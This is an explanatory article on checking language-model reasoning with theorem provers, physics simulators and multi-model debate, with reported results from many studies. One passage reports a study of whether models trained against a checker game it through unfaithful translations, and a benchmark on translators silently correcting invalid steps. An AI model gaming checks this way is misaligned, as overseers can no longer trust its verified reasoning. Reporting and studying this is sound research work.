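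Human readers then checked the explanations that had passed with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found false statements only in QASC, in 2.27 and 1.82 per cent of cases respectively, or about one explanation per model. One false statement was "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is wrong about snakes. A few explanations, mostly in WorldTree, passed by merely restating the problem. Isabelle cannot detect either fault because it takes the axioms as given.

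### The 2025 successor

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, rebuilt the system to improve both the translation and the proofs. (NLI is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.)

The new system parses each sentence before translating it. For "The father and son kicked the ball", the language model first identifies "the father and son" as the subject, "kicked" as the verb and "the ball" as the object. It then maps these onto the agent, event and patient. In the resulting formula, a father *x* and a son *y* are both agents of a kicking event *e*, and a ball *z* is its patient.

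Without the parse, a model might leave out the second agent or invent a predicate that matches nothing in the sentence. Llama 3.1 70B often invented such predicates in the older system.

The system runs two more checks after the translation. In the first, a language model compares each "all" and "some" with general knowledge to catch axioms such as "all animals are mammals". In the second, the system replaces the theorem's conclusion with "False" and uses Isabelle to try to prove it. A proof would mean that the formulas contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an explanation with contradictory axioms would pass whatever it was supposed to show.

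The system also relies less on the language model to write proofs. It first runs Sledgehammer, a tool within Isabelle that calls several automatic provers. The first bartender explanation would probably have passed with this step, since the provers could have found the short proof that the model missed. The language model writes a proof sketch only if Sledgehammer fails, and Sledgehammer then tries to fill in each step. To help with the sketch, a small algebra program works out what the explanation's if–then statements imply together. From "if it is raining, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, the children can't play outside", it derives that the children can't play outside if it is raining.

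In one published example, the premise describes a man and a woman sitting on a park bench, the explanation says that they are at the park, and the hypothesis is "People outside". The provers completed the first two steps of the sketch but failed to get from the man and woman being at the park to their being people who are outside. The failed step shows the model which premises are missing.

The table compares the two systems when they use the same language model. The first pair of columns gives the percentage of explanations that passed within ten rounds, and the second pair gives the average number of language model calls needed to fully refine an explanation.

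| Model and dataset | Passed, 2024 system | Passed, 2025 system | Calls, 2024 system | Calls, 2025 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, e-SNLI | 71 | 89 | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, QASC | 26 | 79 | 38 | 22 |
| GPT-4o, WorldTree | 13 | 56 | 39 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3, e-SNLI | 69 | 95 | 28 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3, QASC | 38 | 90 | 36 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WorldTree | 31 | 73 | 43 | 25 |

Across the four models tested, calls fell by 59 per cent on e-SNLI, 39 per cent on QASC and 31 per cent on WorldTree. On the two science datasets, the 2024 system did worse with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-4, which passed 55 per cent on QASC and 37 per cent on WorldTree. This suggests that a stronger model doesn't automatically produce formulas and proofs that suit a given set of prompts.

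Quan and colleagues measured translation fidelity by using a rule-based program to turn each formula back into rough English and comparing the result with the original sentence. They scored each comparison with cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as two texts become more alike. The average score rose from 0.67 to 0.79 on e-SNLI, from 0.57 to 0.78 on QASC and from 0.42 to 0.60 on WorldTree.

This is a coarse measure. For "The boy is inside of the building", a complete formula produced the reconstruction "Boy in side building", which scored 0.93. A formula that left out the building still scored 0.81. Neither reconstruction has a word for "a", "some" or "all", so the score would probably not change if a formula had "all" where the sentence had "some".

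People who inspected samples of the formulas found many such errors. When the researchers switched off the check on "all" and "some", 38 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's sampled WorldTree translations had an error of this type. Yet the share of explanations that passed barely changed, falling by 3 points on WorldTree and rising slightly on the other two datasets. An axiom that claims too much makes a theorem easier to prove, so the pass rate can't be used to detect this kind of error.

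Repeated runs of the prover on the same formulas can also give different results. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which uses a similar Isabelle loop to check inferences about an agent's intentions, therefore takes a majority vote over several runs. Voting gives a result quickly, but it could discard a good explanation, since a proof found in one run is valid even if the other runs don't find it.

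### Checking each step against its sources

Explanation-Refiner tests whether an explanation as a whole supports one conclusion. Language models usually write longer chains of reasoning, in which each step may draw on the question, a document or common knowledge. *VeriCoT* checks such chains one step at a time with Z3, using a language model to find any missing premises.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

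| Step in the explanation | Premise that supports it | Where the premise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common knowledge |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The document |
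| Charlie qualifies | None needed | Earlier steps |

The second step becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. Nothing established so far mentions ages, so the model proposes the rule ∀*x y*. age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*). Z3 confirms that the rule does not contradict the earlier statements and that the step now follows. The third step follows from the rule in the document because the step is narrower.

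A step can fail because it contradicts what is already established, because the system found no premises to support it (an "ungrounded" step), or because the model cannot translate it. Whether a step counts as contradictory or ungrounded depends on the exact formulas. The *VeriCoT* paper describes "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction, but someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so with the rule above the step would only be ungrounded.

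The language model that supplies the premises could invent one to justify a bad step, so a second language model judges whether each premise really comes from the document or is acceptable common knowledge. On the three test sets, the second model accepted 87 to 96 per cent of the premises attributed to the document and 84 to 93 per cent of those attributed to common knowledge.

The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles and on questions about biomedicine and tax law. The last column of the table is derived from the published figures.

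| Test set | Explanations that passed (%) | Right answers among those that passed (%) | Right answers among the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45 | 94 | 61 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25 | 84 | 80 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15 | 87 | 79 |

For the logic puzzles, a pass is a good sign that the answer is right, but it is very weak evidence for the biomedical questions, where explanations that failed led to right answers almost as often as those that passed. The check also rejected about five in six of the tax explanations that reached the right answer. Some of these surely contained bad steps, but the figures don't show how many.

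An adapted version of Explanation-Refiner passed even fewer explanations: 15 per cent on the puzzles, 1.5 per cent in biomedicine and 7 per cent in tax law. But its passes in tax law were more reliable, with the answer right in 92 per cent of cases.

When Claude revised its reasoning using the solver's error reports, the pass rates rose to 60, 33 and 25 per cent. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 75.8 to 74.1 per cent on the puzzles, from 81.4 to 82.0 in biomedicine and from 80.0 to 81.4 in tax law. The revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify without changing its conclusions.

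*LogicTrack* performs a similar check while the model is still writing. If a step scores too low, the model receives a short error report and rewrites from that step, so later steps don't build on a faulty one. Across eight datasets and seven models, including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5-nano, the system improved on ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 133 of 168 comparisons. But two of the three measures depend on the solver's verdicts, which the system is designed to improve, and the tests gave ordinary reasoning no extra attempts to match the rewrites.

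The effect on accuracy was less consistent. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 54 to 80 per cent on ProofWriter but fell from 62 to 55 on LogiQA, another reasoning test. For Gemini 2.5 on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, the share of steps that the solver could not verify fell from 76 to 28 per cent, while accuracy fell from 79 to 78. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly even without LogicTrack. About 11 per cent of its steps failed the check, and LogicTrack reduced that only to 10. Because the model was so accurate, many of the remaining failures may come from the translation or the solver's limits more than from the reasoning.

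### Locating the error in a proof about a program

A solver can also help when another tool checks the final answer. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) use Z3 only to find where a model's reasoning went wrong. They use a separate program, Frama-C, to check whether the answer is right.

The task is to find loop invariants, which are properties that hold before a loop (a part of a program that runs repeatedly) starts and after every pass. Programmers need them to prove that a loop does what it should. In one example, a variable *a* starts at 0, and each of *m* passes either adds 1 to it or subtracts 1. A counter *j* starts at 1 and goes up by 1 after each pass, and the loop stops once *j* exceeds *m*. The goal is to prove that *a* ends up between −*m* and *m*.

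GPT-4o proposed that *a* always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1, and that *j* is at least 1. Both properties are true, but Frama-C could not prove the goal from them. The LORIS system then prompted the model to explain step by step why its invariants were enough. The model wrote that *j* > *m* when the loop ends, then substituted *j* = *m* + 1.

A second session of the language model translated that step into the formula *j* > *m* → *j* = *m* + 1. Z3 rejected it because the stated invariants also allowed *j* to be *m* + 2 or larger. LORIS reported this exact error to the model, which added the missing invariant, *j* ≤ *m* + 1, and the proof succeeded. When the researchers had told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the good invariant about *a* with the goal itself, which Frama-C can't prove as an invariant.

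LORIS translates each key inference into a separate if–then formula, labelled with the sentence it came from, so a failed formula can be traced to that sentence. Li and colleagues chose this approach over having the model write a full proof for a proof assistant. Such proofs often fail over details unrelated to the reasoning, for instance because a line supplies *m* = *n* where the program requires *n* = *m*. After finding an error, LORIS treats the faulty conclusion as given when it checks later steps, so that one mistake doesn't make everything after it look wrong.

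With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 test programs at least once in five runs, and 93.1 per cent of all runs succeeded. Of the 2,141 successful runs, 1,259 succeeded at the first attempt and 882 needed feedback. Two earlier systems, which give the model counterexamples instead of checking its reasoning, solved 414 and 409 programs under the same limits on time and tokens. On 50 harder programs, GPT-4.1 solved 45, while o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each solved 47.

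The researchers inspected 108 translated steps and judged 90 correct. One recurring mistake was to translate the instruction that adds 1 to *x* as the equation *x* = *x* + 1, which no number satisfies. Such mistakes can make the model try to fix an error that doesn't exist or miss a real one. But they can't cause LORIS to accept a wrong invariant, because Frama-C checks every proposal against the program itself. This design is safer than Explanation-Refiner's, where the translation determines the verdict.

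Feedback about single steps can also fail to make a model reconsider the assumption behind them. In one program that LORIS failed to solve, a branch that makes a variable negative can never run. The model assumed that it could, and its later attempts still tried to accommodate negative values despite corrections to individual steps.

### Training models to work with a solver

The systems described so far prompt general-purpose models to write formulas. Several projects in 2026 instead trained small models to do this. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models to write programs for Z3, read its output and repair their work over several turns. On 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, training raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 85.6 to 97.0 per cent. The share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1 to 91.7 per cent. Its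 average number of solver calls fell from 4.10 to 2.52, which suggests that more of its early translations were usable.

*VeriLogic* (2026) trained three small models on reasoning that Lean had checked, and allowed up to three repairs when a proof failed. Each model's average accuracy on six logic benchmarks was 1.8 to 6.4 points higher than with its best competing method. *VeriCoT* found a similar benefit a year earlier. A small model trained on verified explanations reached 51.1 per cent on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3 per cent for one trained on a random selection of explanations.

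Training a model to satisfy a checker could teach it to cheat, for example by translating a hard problem into an easier one. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models for this on 303 logic problems in Lean. When the same model wrote the translation and the proof together, the study found no systematic cheating, and 94 to 98 per cent of the model's definite answers were correct. Splitting translation and proof into separate stages did not eliminate unfaithful translations, which appeared elsewhere in the process. The study also found that current detection methods miss some kinds of unfaithful translation entirely.

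A translator can also hide an error by correcting it. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematical reasoning, requires a translation to be faithful even when the original step is invalid. Suppose a model reasons that *a* > *b* and *c* > *b*, so *a* > *c*, which doesn't follow. If the translator changes *c* > *b* to *b* > *c*, the step becomes valid and the solver accepts it, but the error remains in the explanation that the user reads.

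## Checking explanations with physics engines and physical laws

A physics engine is a program that computes how objects move. The user lists the objects in a scene, their shapes and masses, where they start and what forces act on them. The engine works out each object's acceleration, uses it to update the object's speed and position a few thousandths of a second later, and repeats this until the simulated time runs out. It outputs a trace, which is a table of every object's state at every step. The engine already contains the laws of motion, so the user doesn't have to write them out as premises, as they would for a logic solver.

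Suppose a model writes: "Two balls of the same size slide from rest down a frictionless ramp 1.25 metres high. The heavier one is moving faster at the bottom, because gravity pulls it harder." Gravity does pull it harder, but a heavier ball also needs more force for the same acceleration, and the two effects cancel. A ball of mass *m* starts with potential energy *mgh* and ends with kinetic energy ½*mv*². Setting these equal removes *m* and gives *v* = √(2*gh*) = √(2 × 9.81 × 1.25), or 4.95 m/s for both balls.

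An engine gets the same number in small steps. If the ramp slopes at 30 degrees, each ball accelerates at 4.905 m/s². The engine adds about 0.0245 m/s to each ball's speed in each 0.005-second step, and after 202 steps both balls reach the bottom at 4.95 m/s, which refutes the claim.

Adding air to the simulation changes the result. Drag depends on a ball's size and speed but not on its mass, so it slows a light ball more than a heavy one of the same size. If both balls are 10 cm across and they weigh 1 kg and 20 g, the standard drag formula gives final speeds of about 4.9 and 4.3 m/s. The heavier ball lands first, which supports the model's conclusion, even though the explanation leaves out air resistance, which causes the difference. Both simulations are correct, but they encode different situations, so the verdict on the claim depends on which one the validator sets up.

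Researchers can use physics engines and physical laws in three ways. They can run a simulation to supply facts before the model answers, test what the model wrote, or use a simulator to generate problems and grade answers during training. Only the second use checks the explanation itself.

### Simulating before the model answers

Giving a language model the results of a simulation goes back to *Mind's Eye* (2022). In its main example, two baseballs fall from the same height, and a language model without the simulation answers that the heavier one lands first because it has more mass "and therefore more gravity". Mind's Eye uses a second model to turn the question into code for MuJoCo, a physics engine from Google DeepMind. It then runs the simulation and adds the result to the prompt before the language model answers.

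Without this help, GPT-3 got 24 per cent of the physics questions right, or 38.2 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples. Across 39 tasks, *Mind's Eye* raised accuracy by an average of 27.9 percentage points without examples and 46.0 with them. The system doesn't check what the model writes afterwards. A model told that both balls land together will probably give the right answer, but it could still give a bad reason for it.

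Mind's Eye runs the engine once per question. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model design its own experiments in MuJoCo, using 26 tools for actions such as applying forces, advancing time and taking measurements. In one task, the model must identify which sphere is hollow from the way it rolls. Across 105 scenes, seven models scored between 25 and 67 per cent, depending on the model and the number of rounds allowed. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50 per cent whether it had 5 rounds or 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 29.5 to 66.7 per cent.

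Many failures came from poor use of the simulator. In one scene, the model had to find the angle at which an object starts to slide down a slope. It stopped after two of its five rounds and submitted the slope's existing angle. Chan and colleagues also measured what share of the numerical statements in each model's reasoning came from a tool result. The share was 51 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 74 per cent for GLM-5, yet DeepSeek R1 answered slightly more questions correctly. Access to an engine therefore doesn't ensure that a model's explanation uses the engine's results.

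A trace is also hard for a language model to read, because a few seconds of motion can fill thousands of rows. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) convert the trace into a list of events, such as "ball collision" or "cushion rebound", with the time and the objects involved. A short program detects each kind of event. A language model proposes many candidate programs, and an automatic score favours those that give similar output for similar motions and add something new to the collection.

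They tested the event lists on three sets of puzzles. In PoolTool, the model chooses a shot to pot the 9-ball, sees what happened and tries again, up to ten times. In PHYRE, it places a ball so that two other objects end up touching, and in I-PHYRE it removes objects at chosen moments to make another one fall. The baseline showed the model images of each attempt, while the new method showed it only the starting image and the list of events. The table gives success rates for Qwen 3.6 27B, the best of five models.

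| Puzzles | Images only (%) | Events named by people (%) | Events named by a model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 13.2 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| I-PHYRE | 45.4 | 55.5 | 51.6 |
| PoolTool | 49.4 | 86.5 | 87.4 |

The gain depends heavily on the puzzle. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, improved by more than 35 points at pool but by only 1 or 2 points on PHYRE, where the gain was well within the variation between runs.

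These scores measure the choice of action and provide little evidence about explanations. In a separate, more relevant experiment, a hundred people watched videos of the simulations and rated how accurately a written summary described each one. They gave higher ratings to summaries that a language model wrote from the event lists than to those it wrote from images alone.

The event detectors can be wrong too. Some candidate detectors used arbitrary cut-offs, such as a cue-ball speed above 0.2. Others treated unevenly spaced frames as evenly spaced, so a long gap between frames registered as a high speed. Memery and Subr warn that a high automatic score doesn't guarantee that a detector is physically accurate.

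An event list can also be used to test a statement about what happened. Memery and Subr have a language model turn a goal into a short program that looks for the right events in the right order. For the goal "Pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a ...", the program checks for the pot and for cushion rebounds. As with the ramp, the error is in the encoding, because the program also requires the cue ball to curve around the black ball and finish near a particular spot. Neither condition is in the goal, so a straight shot that achieved the goal would score lower.

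### Rebuilding an answer for a human reader

Physicists often check a solution by considering extreme cases, such as an enormous mass or zero friction. This is slow with a written solution because the reader has to redo the calculation for each case. In *Advancing AI-Scientist Understanding*, Xu, Kimlee and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns a model's answer into something the reader can run.

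One language model condenses the answer into clear steps. Another lists the physical quantities, equations and assumptions the answer relies on, many of which it may have left unstated. The system then writes these as a Python program and adds an interactive page where a scientist can change the inputs. A final model, called the tester, tries unusual inputs and reports anything suspicious. In the ramp example, the scientist could double one ball's mass and see whether the calculated speed changed.

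In the main example, a potato gun fires a potato through air. GPT-4o used a Python tool but got the wrong answer because its model of the physics was wrong. The tester varied the launch speed and the air-resistance constant, and concluded that this model was flawed. This checks the explanation itself, since the tester examined how the stated physics behaved under new conditions without comparing the result with a known answer.

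The rebuilt version is useful only if it matches the original answer. GPT-4o's rebuilt versions gave the same numbers as the original answers on 46 of 50 textbook problems. A GPT-4o grader rated their physics highly consistent with the original in 47 cases and moderately consistent in the other three. The system therefore usually preserves the answer, including any mistakes in it. These figures don't measure how many mistakes a reader would find. The potato gun is a single promising case, and Xu and colleagues did not compare readers who had the interactive page with readers who had only the written solution.

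### Testing the reasoning against 147 laws

A model can reason correctly about the wrong situation. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a ball slides along a horizontal rail from A to B, and then along a quarter-circle into an electric field. The model wrongly wrote that B was higher than A, which led to an impossible negative value for the square of the ball's speed. It then removed the contradiction by setting the electric field to zero instead of correcting the heights.

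Yang and colleagues use the term "modelling drift" for reasoning that alters the problem it is meant to solve. Checking whether each step follows from the last may not catch this drift, because the steps can be consistent with the altered problem. Yang and colleagues therefore train models with a reward based on comparing the reasoning with the physics of the original problem.

The tests come from a library of 147 templates. Each template contains a general law, such as conservation of energy, and the conditions under which it applies. Yang and colleagues extracted the laws from the reference solutions to PhysReason, a set of 1,200 physics problems, and removed duplicates. For each training problem, a language model selects the relevant templates, fills in the problem's quantities and writes a set of small tests. Generating the tests for 1,080 problems cost $5.35.

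The model in training writes its solution in two parts. The first describes the situation, including the objects, assumptions, laws and equations. The second gives the derivation in pseudocode, a simplified form of program code. A small language model translates the pseudocode into Python, and the tests then run on the result. Each solution faces about seven tests on average, of three main kinds. Applied to the ramp, they would work like this:

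- **Physical laws:** The test checks whether the stated speed satisfies ½*mv*² = *mgh*.
- **Internal consistency:** The test checks whether the stated distance, time and acceleration agree with one another.
- **Response to changes:** The test runs the same derivation with new inputs. A ramp 10 per cent higher should raise the speed by about 4.9 per cent, and doubling a ball's mass should leave it unchanged.

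The claim that the heavier ball is faster would fail the test on mass. So would a derivation whose formula depended on mass but happened to give 4.95 m/s for a 1 kg ball. Comparing only that ball's speed with the expected answer would miss the formula's error.

The derivation's score is the share of tests it passes. To score the description, a language model extracts the laws, assumptions and links between equations from both the text being scored and the reference solution, and a fixed formula measures how well they match. The description and the derivation each count for 40 per cent of the reward, and the final answer counts for 20 per cent.

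The table shows the average percentage of sub-questions answered correctly on held-out PhysReason problems. The judge is a language model that reads the whole solution and scores it from 1 to 5, without seeing the reference answer. It did better than two other judges that Yang and colleagues tried.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
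| Final answer only | 30.4 | 32.8 | 22.5 |
| Language model judge | 32.6 | 37.1 | 23.0 |
| Description, law tests and answer | 44.8 | 47.9 | 30.6 |

Without the score for the description, the 8B model still reached 45.3, so the law tests were effective even when combined only with the final answer. Some of the improvement, however, depended on an earlier stage in which the models studied worked solutions in the new two-part format. When Yang and colleagues skipped that stage, the 8B model scored 37.3 with the full reward and 31.4 with a judge that could see the reference solution. Adding the two-part solutions to the judge's version raised its score only to 32.9. The reward alone therefore added about 6 points over that judge, and it worked much better in combination with the new format.

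The trained 8B model also did better on physics olympiad problems, scoring 15.2 per cent compared with 6.2 per cent for the version trained on final answers. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, a version trained without the preparatory stage scored 56.7 per cent, compared with 46.7 per cent. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is only three problems.

All these results measure only whether answers are right. The training tests the reasoning, but the published comparisons don't show how many of the final explanations are free of errors.

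### Where the law tests fail

Yang and colleagues compared the test results with whether the final answer was right. Among solutions that had the right answer and ran successfully, 89.7 per cent passed every test, 5.4 per cent passed some and 4.9 per cent received no credit. They also report a false-positive rate of 15.8 per cent, where a false positive is a solution that passed the tests despite a wrong answer.

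The 4.9 per cent figure leaves out solutions that crashed. Of all solutions, 11.8 per cent scored zero because the Python code failed to run, and another 7.0 per cent because the translator couldn't match the solution's variables to those in the tests. Some of these solutions may have contained good physics, so the true share of good work the system rejected is probably higher.

One correct solution lost marks because of a sign convention. The problem concerned a gas that was compressed, expanded and cooled. The change in the gas's internal energy can correctly be written as heat minus the work done *by* the gas, or as heat plus the work done *on* it. The tests used the first form and the solution used the second, so the solution's values for work had the opposite sign to those in the tests. Four of the nine tests failed as a result, and the score fell to 0.56.

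Another solution passed every test despite giving a wrong answer. The problem, about an electrical circuit, required adding two terms, each equal to *R*/2*L*. The pseudocode computed the sum correctly, but the written answer gave *R*/2*L* instead of *R*/*L*. The tests checked only the variables in the code, so they missed the error. This was the most common kind of false positive, so Yang and colleagues kept the final answer in the reward.

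The tests can't yet serve as a general validator for new questions, because the language model that writes them uses the reference solution and the correct answer to decide which quantities and relations to test. Both are available during training. After that, the trained model answers without a checker, so users receive untested explanations.

### Training on problems made by a simulator

A physics engine can supply the answers to questions about the scenes it simulates. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) uses this to produce training problems without human authors. Its system, Sim2Reason, assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and springs, simulates them in MuJoCo, and generates questions about quantities such as a block's speed after three seconds. The system rewards the model if its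 final number is within 5 per cent of the simulated value, but doesn't check its reasoning.

This can reward a bad explanation. For example, if a block rests on a wedge that can also slide, a model might treat the two as a single object and still get the right number. To prevent this, Prabhudesai and colleagues simulate each scene again with one part removed or with moving parts fixed together. If the answer stays the same, they discard the question, because a solver could ignore part of the physics and still get it right. This removes about 15 per cent of the questions.

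The filter made a large difference for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B. It solved 5.7 per cent of mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad before training, 7.1 per cent after training on unfiltered questions, and 13.2 per cent after training on filtered ones. A version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems solved 10.0 per cent. Carefully designed questions can therefore make up for some of what a final-answer check misses.

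Larger models improved as well. Qwen2.5 32B rose from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent on the olympiad problems, and the stronger Qwen3 30B rose from 35.6 to 40.0. There were only 77 problems, so each of the five models gained between three and six correct answers. All five also improved on 512 problems from a physics textbook, by 1.8 to 7.6 points.

Even a physics engine can give the wrong answer if the simulation includes events the question assumes won't happen, such as a block hitting a pulley or falling off a surface. Sim2Reason looks for sudden jumps in acceleration and discards the recording from that point on.

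Prabhudesai and colleagues first had models write simulations to answer questions, but the models often produced code that failed to run or misrepresented the physics. They later picked three real exam questions that Sim2Reason's existing parts could not express, and asked a language model agent to simulate them. The agent succeeded with one when it wrote MuJoCo's own scene files, and with all three, after minor corrections, when it worked in the style of Sim2Reason's simpler notation, which describes a scene as parts and the connections between them. Three questions are too few to establish a success rate, but the result suggests that a model writing simulations for a validator would do better with such a notation than with the engine's own files.

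In *FEABench*, Mudur, Cui and colleagues (2025) had language models operate an engineering program that simulates heat, stress and other effects. With the best method, 88 per cent of the commands ran. A command can run and still use the wrong units, so they added a language model that roughly estimates the answer in advance and compares the simulation with the problem description. If the estimate for the ramp were 5 m/s, a simulated speed of 50 m/s would need another look. The estimate wouldn't reveal missing air resistance, because 4.3 m/s is also close to 5 m/s.

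### Worlds with one object removed

Explanations often include causal claims, such as "the ball missed the pit because a wall was in the way." A single simulation shows that the ball hit the wall and missed the pit, but testing whether the wall made the difference requires running the scene again without the wall.

*PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on questions of this kind. The model, which can process both video and text, writes a program that describes a scene. The physics engine rejects the scene if its geometry is invalid or the required events don't occur. It simulates each accepted scene twice from the same starting conditions, once as written and once with an object removed. A fixed program then uses the difference to produce a multiple-choice question, such as which wall to remove so that the ball lands in the pit. The engine tries every option, so the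 correct answer doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The same model then watches a video of the original scene and chooses an answer, scoring 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. A paired simulation could directly test the causal claim in an explanation, but PhysEvolve uses it only to grade the chosen option, so a model that picked the right wall for a bad reason would receive full marks.

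Hu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original, Qwen3-VL 8B, and with a simpler method that ran each scene once and gave partial credit for answers close to the correct value.

| Test | Original model (%) | Single run, partial credit (%) | PhysEvolve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysBench, all questions | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| PhysBench, throwing | 46.1 | 45.9 | 54.9 |
| ContPhy, effect of removing an object | 44.3 | 43.4 | 51.6 |
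| ContPhy, getting an object into a pit | 20.0 | 25.6 | 44.4 |
| CausalPhys, all questions | 53.9 | 55.8 | 54.5 |

The largest gains are on questions that resemble the training problems. The ContPhy questions involve cloth, ropes and liquids, which were absent from the training scenes, so the model learned something that applies beyond solid objects. When Hu and colleagues removed the paired simulations and the questions that relied on them, the score on the pit questions fell to 21.1 per cent. But the model gained less than a point overall on PhysBench, and the simpler method did better on CausalPhys, which uses real videos. All the results come from a single training run.

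Partial credit was a poor guide during training. When the simpler method asked the model to predict a future state, the average reward was 0.373 out of 1, but the model gave no exact answers in 100 rounds. On questions about an object's starting velocity and other earlier conditions, the average reward was 0.664, but only 6.6 per cent of answers were exactly right. In 746 cases, the model simply answered that the object started at rest.

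## Models that criticise and revise each other's answers

Suppose a patient asks why a doctor prescribed a particular drug, and a model replies with an accurate account of how chemists discovered it. Search results would support every sentence and a logic solver would find no contradiction, but the reply doesn't answer the question. Another language model could point this out just by reading the reply. It needs no simulator or formal language, so it avoids the translation step that causes many of the errors in tool-based checking.

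A model can also assess plausibility. The story of the startled bird and the worm might pass a prover's check, but a model can use information about birds to flag it as far-fetched.

Different models may also know different parts of an answer. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found 19 cases in which a team of weak or middling models scored at least 10 points above its best member on a test of knowledge. The models in their debates changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 per cent.

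### How the models exchange criticism

The simplest arrangement is self-critique. In Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model writes an answer, criticises it in response to a second prompt, and rewrites it in response to a third. The cycle repeats until the model finds nothing more to fix or reaches a set limit. The method works with any model and any kind of text, but a model that wrongly treats a 20 per cent rise and a 20 per cent fall as cancelling out may well repeat the error when it reviews its answer.

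Peer debate uses several models, or several copies of the same one. Most recent studies use a protocol published in 2023 by Du, Li and colleagues, who reported gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Suppose three models receive the coat problem with a starting price of £100. In the first round, they answer separately. Two give £100, with the explanation that the changes cancel, and the third gives £96, with the explanation that the reduction applies to the raised price. In the second round, each model receives the other two answers and explanations, then keeps or changes its own answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the system takes a majority vote.

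A vote after the first round would have given £100. If the two mistaken models follow the third one's reasoning, the debate ends at £96. But the third model might switch to £100, and then all three would agree on the wrong answer.

Designers can have each model read every other answer or only a few, or have a central model combine all the answers into one. They can also vary the instructions. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt that asks models to revise "if needed" with one that first makes them name the most important agreement or disagreement affecting correctness. The two prompts led to almost the same final accuracy, 78.1 and 78.2 per cent.

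Another option is to assign roles. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes prompts for a debate that starts with one model's answer. An "affirmative" debater is told that this answer is correct and gives reasons for it, while a "negative" debater must disagree and argue for its own answer. After each round, a moderator considers whether one side is clearly better. Assigning the negative role guarantees an objection, which is useful when models agree too easily. But the negative debater has to object even when the first answer is right, so the moderator must be able to recognise a bad objection.

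Roles can also be personalities or professions. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 100 such roles, from a "meticulous analyst" to a Zen master who speaks in riddles, hoping that different styles of thinking would expose different errors.

Finally, a team can mix models from different developers, which are more likely to make different errors than copies of one model. Copies share their training and therefore many of their mistakes, and giving them different prompts doesn't change that training.

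### Debate against a simple vote

The main objection to peer debate is that its gains come only from generating more answers. A debate among five models produces at least ten answers, and extra answers help even without any discussion.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this by taking a vote before any discussion. They ran teams of five copies of one model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which each copy read all the others' answers.

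| Model | One answer (%) | Vote on five first answers (%) | After two rounds of debate (%) | After five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Two rounds of debate improve on single answers, but the vote does better than either debate and takes much less computation, because it uses only the answers given before the debate begins. The worst case was Qwen on arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99 per cent with the vote to 76 per cent after two rounds of debate. Debate did better on some tests, including common-sense questions, where it raised Qwen's score from 83.0 to 85.7 per cent.

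### Why mixing answers need not improve them

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of debate. It works as if each language model had a bag of counters, with one colour for each possible answer, and answered by drawing a counter and putting it back. If a bag holds ten counters, four for the right answer and three for each of two wrong ones, the language model is right with probability 0.4.

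Five models start with identical bags. After the first round, each model looks at all five answers, including its own, and adds a counter of the matching colour for each. On average, two of the five answers are right, so the bag then holds six counters for the right answer out of fifteen, which is again 0.4.

The same calculation works for any numbers. If a bag holds *A* counters, a share *p* of them for the right answer, and the model sees *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, the expected new share is

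(*Ap* + *np*)/(*A* + *n*) = *p*.

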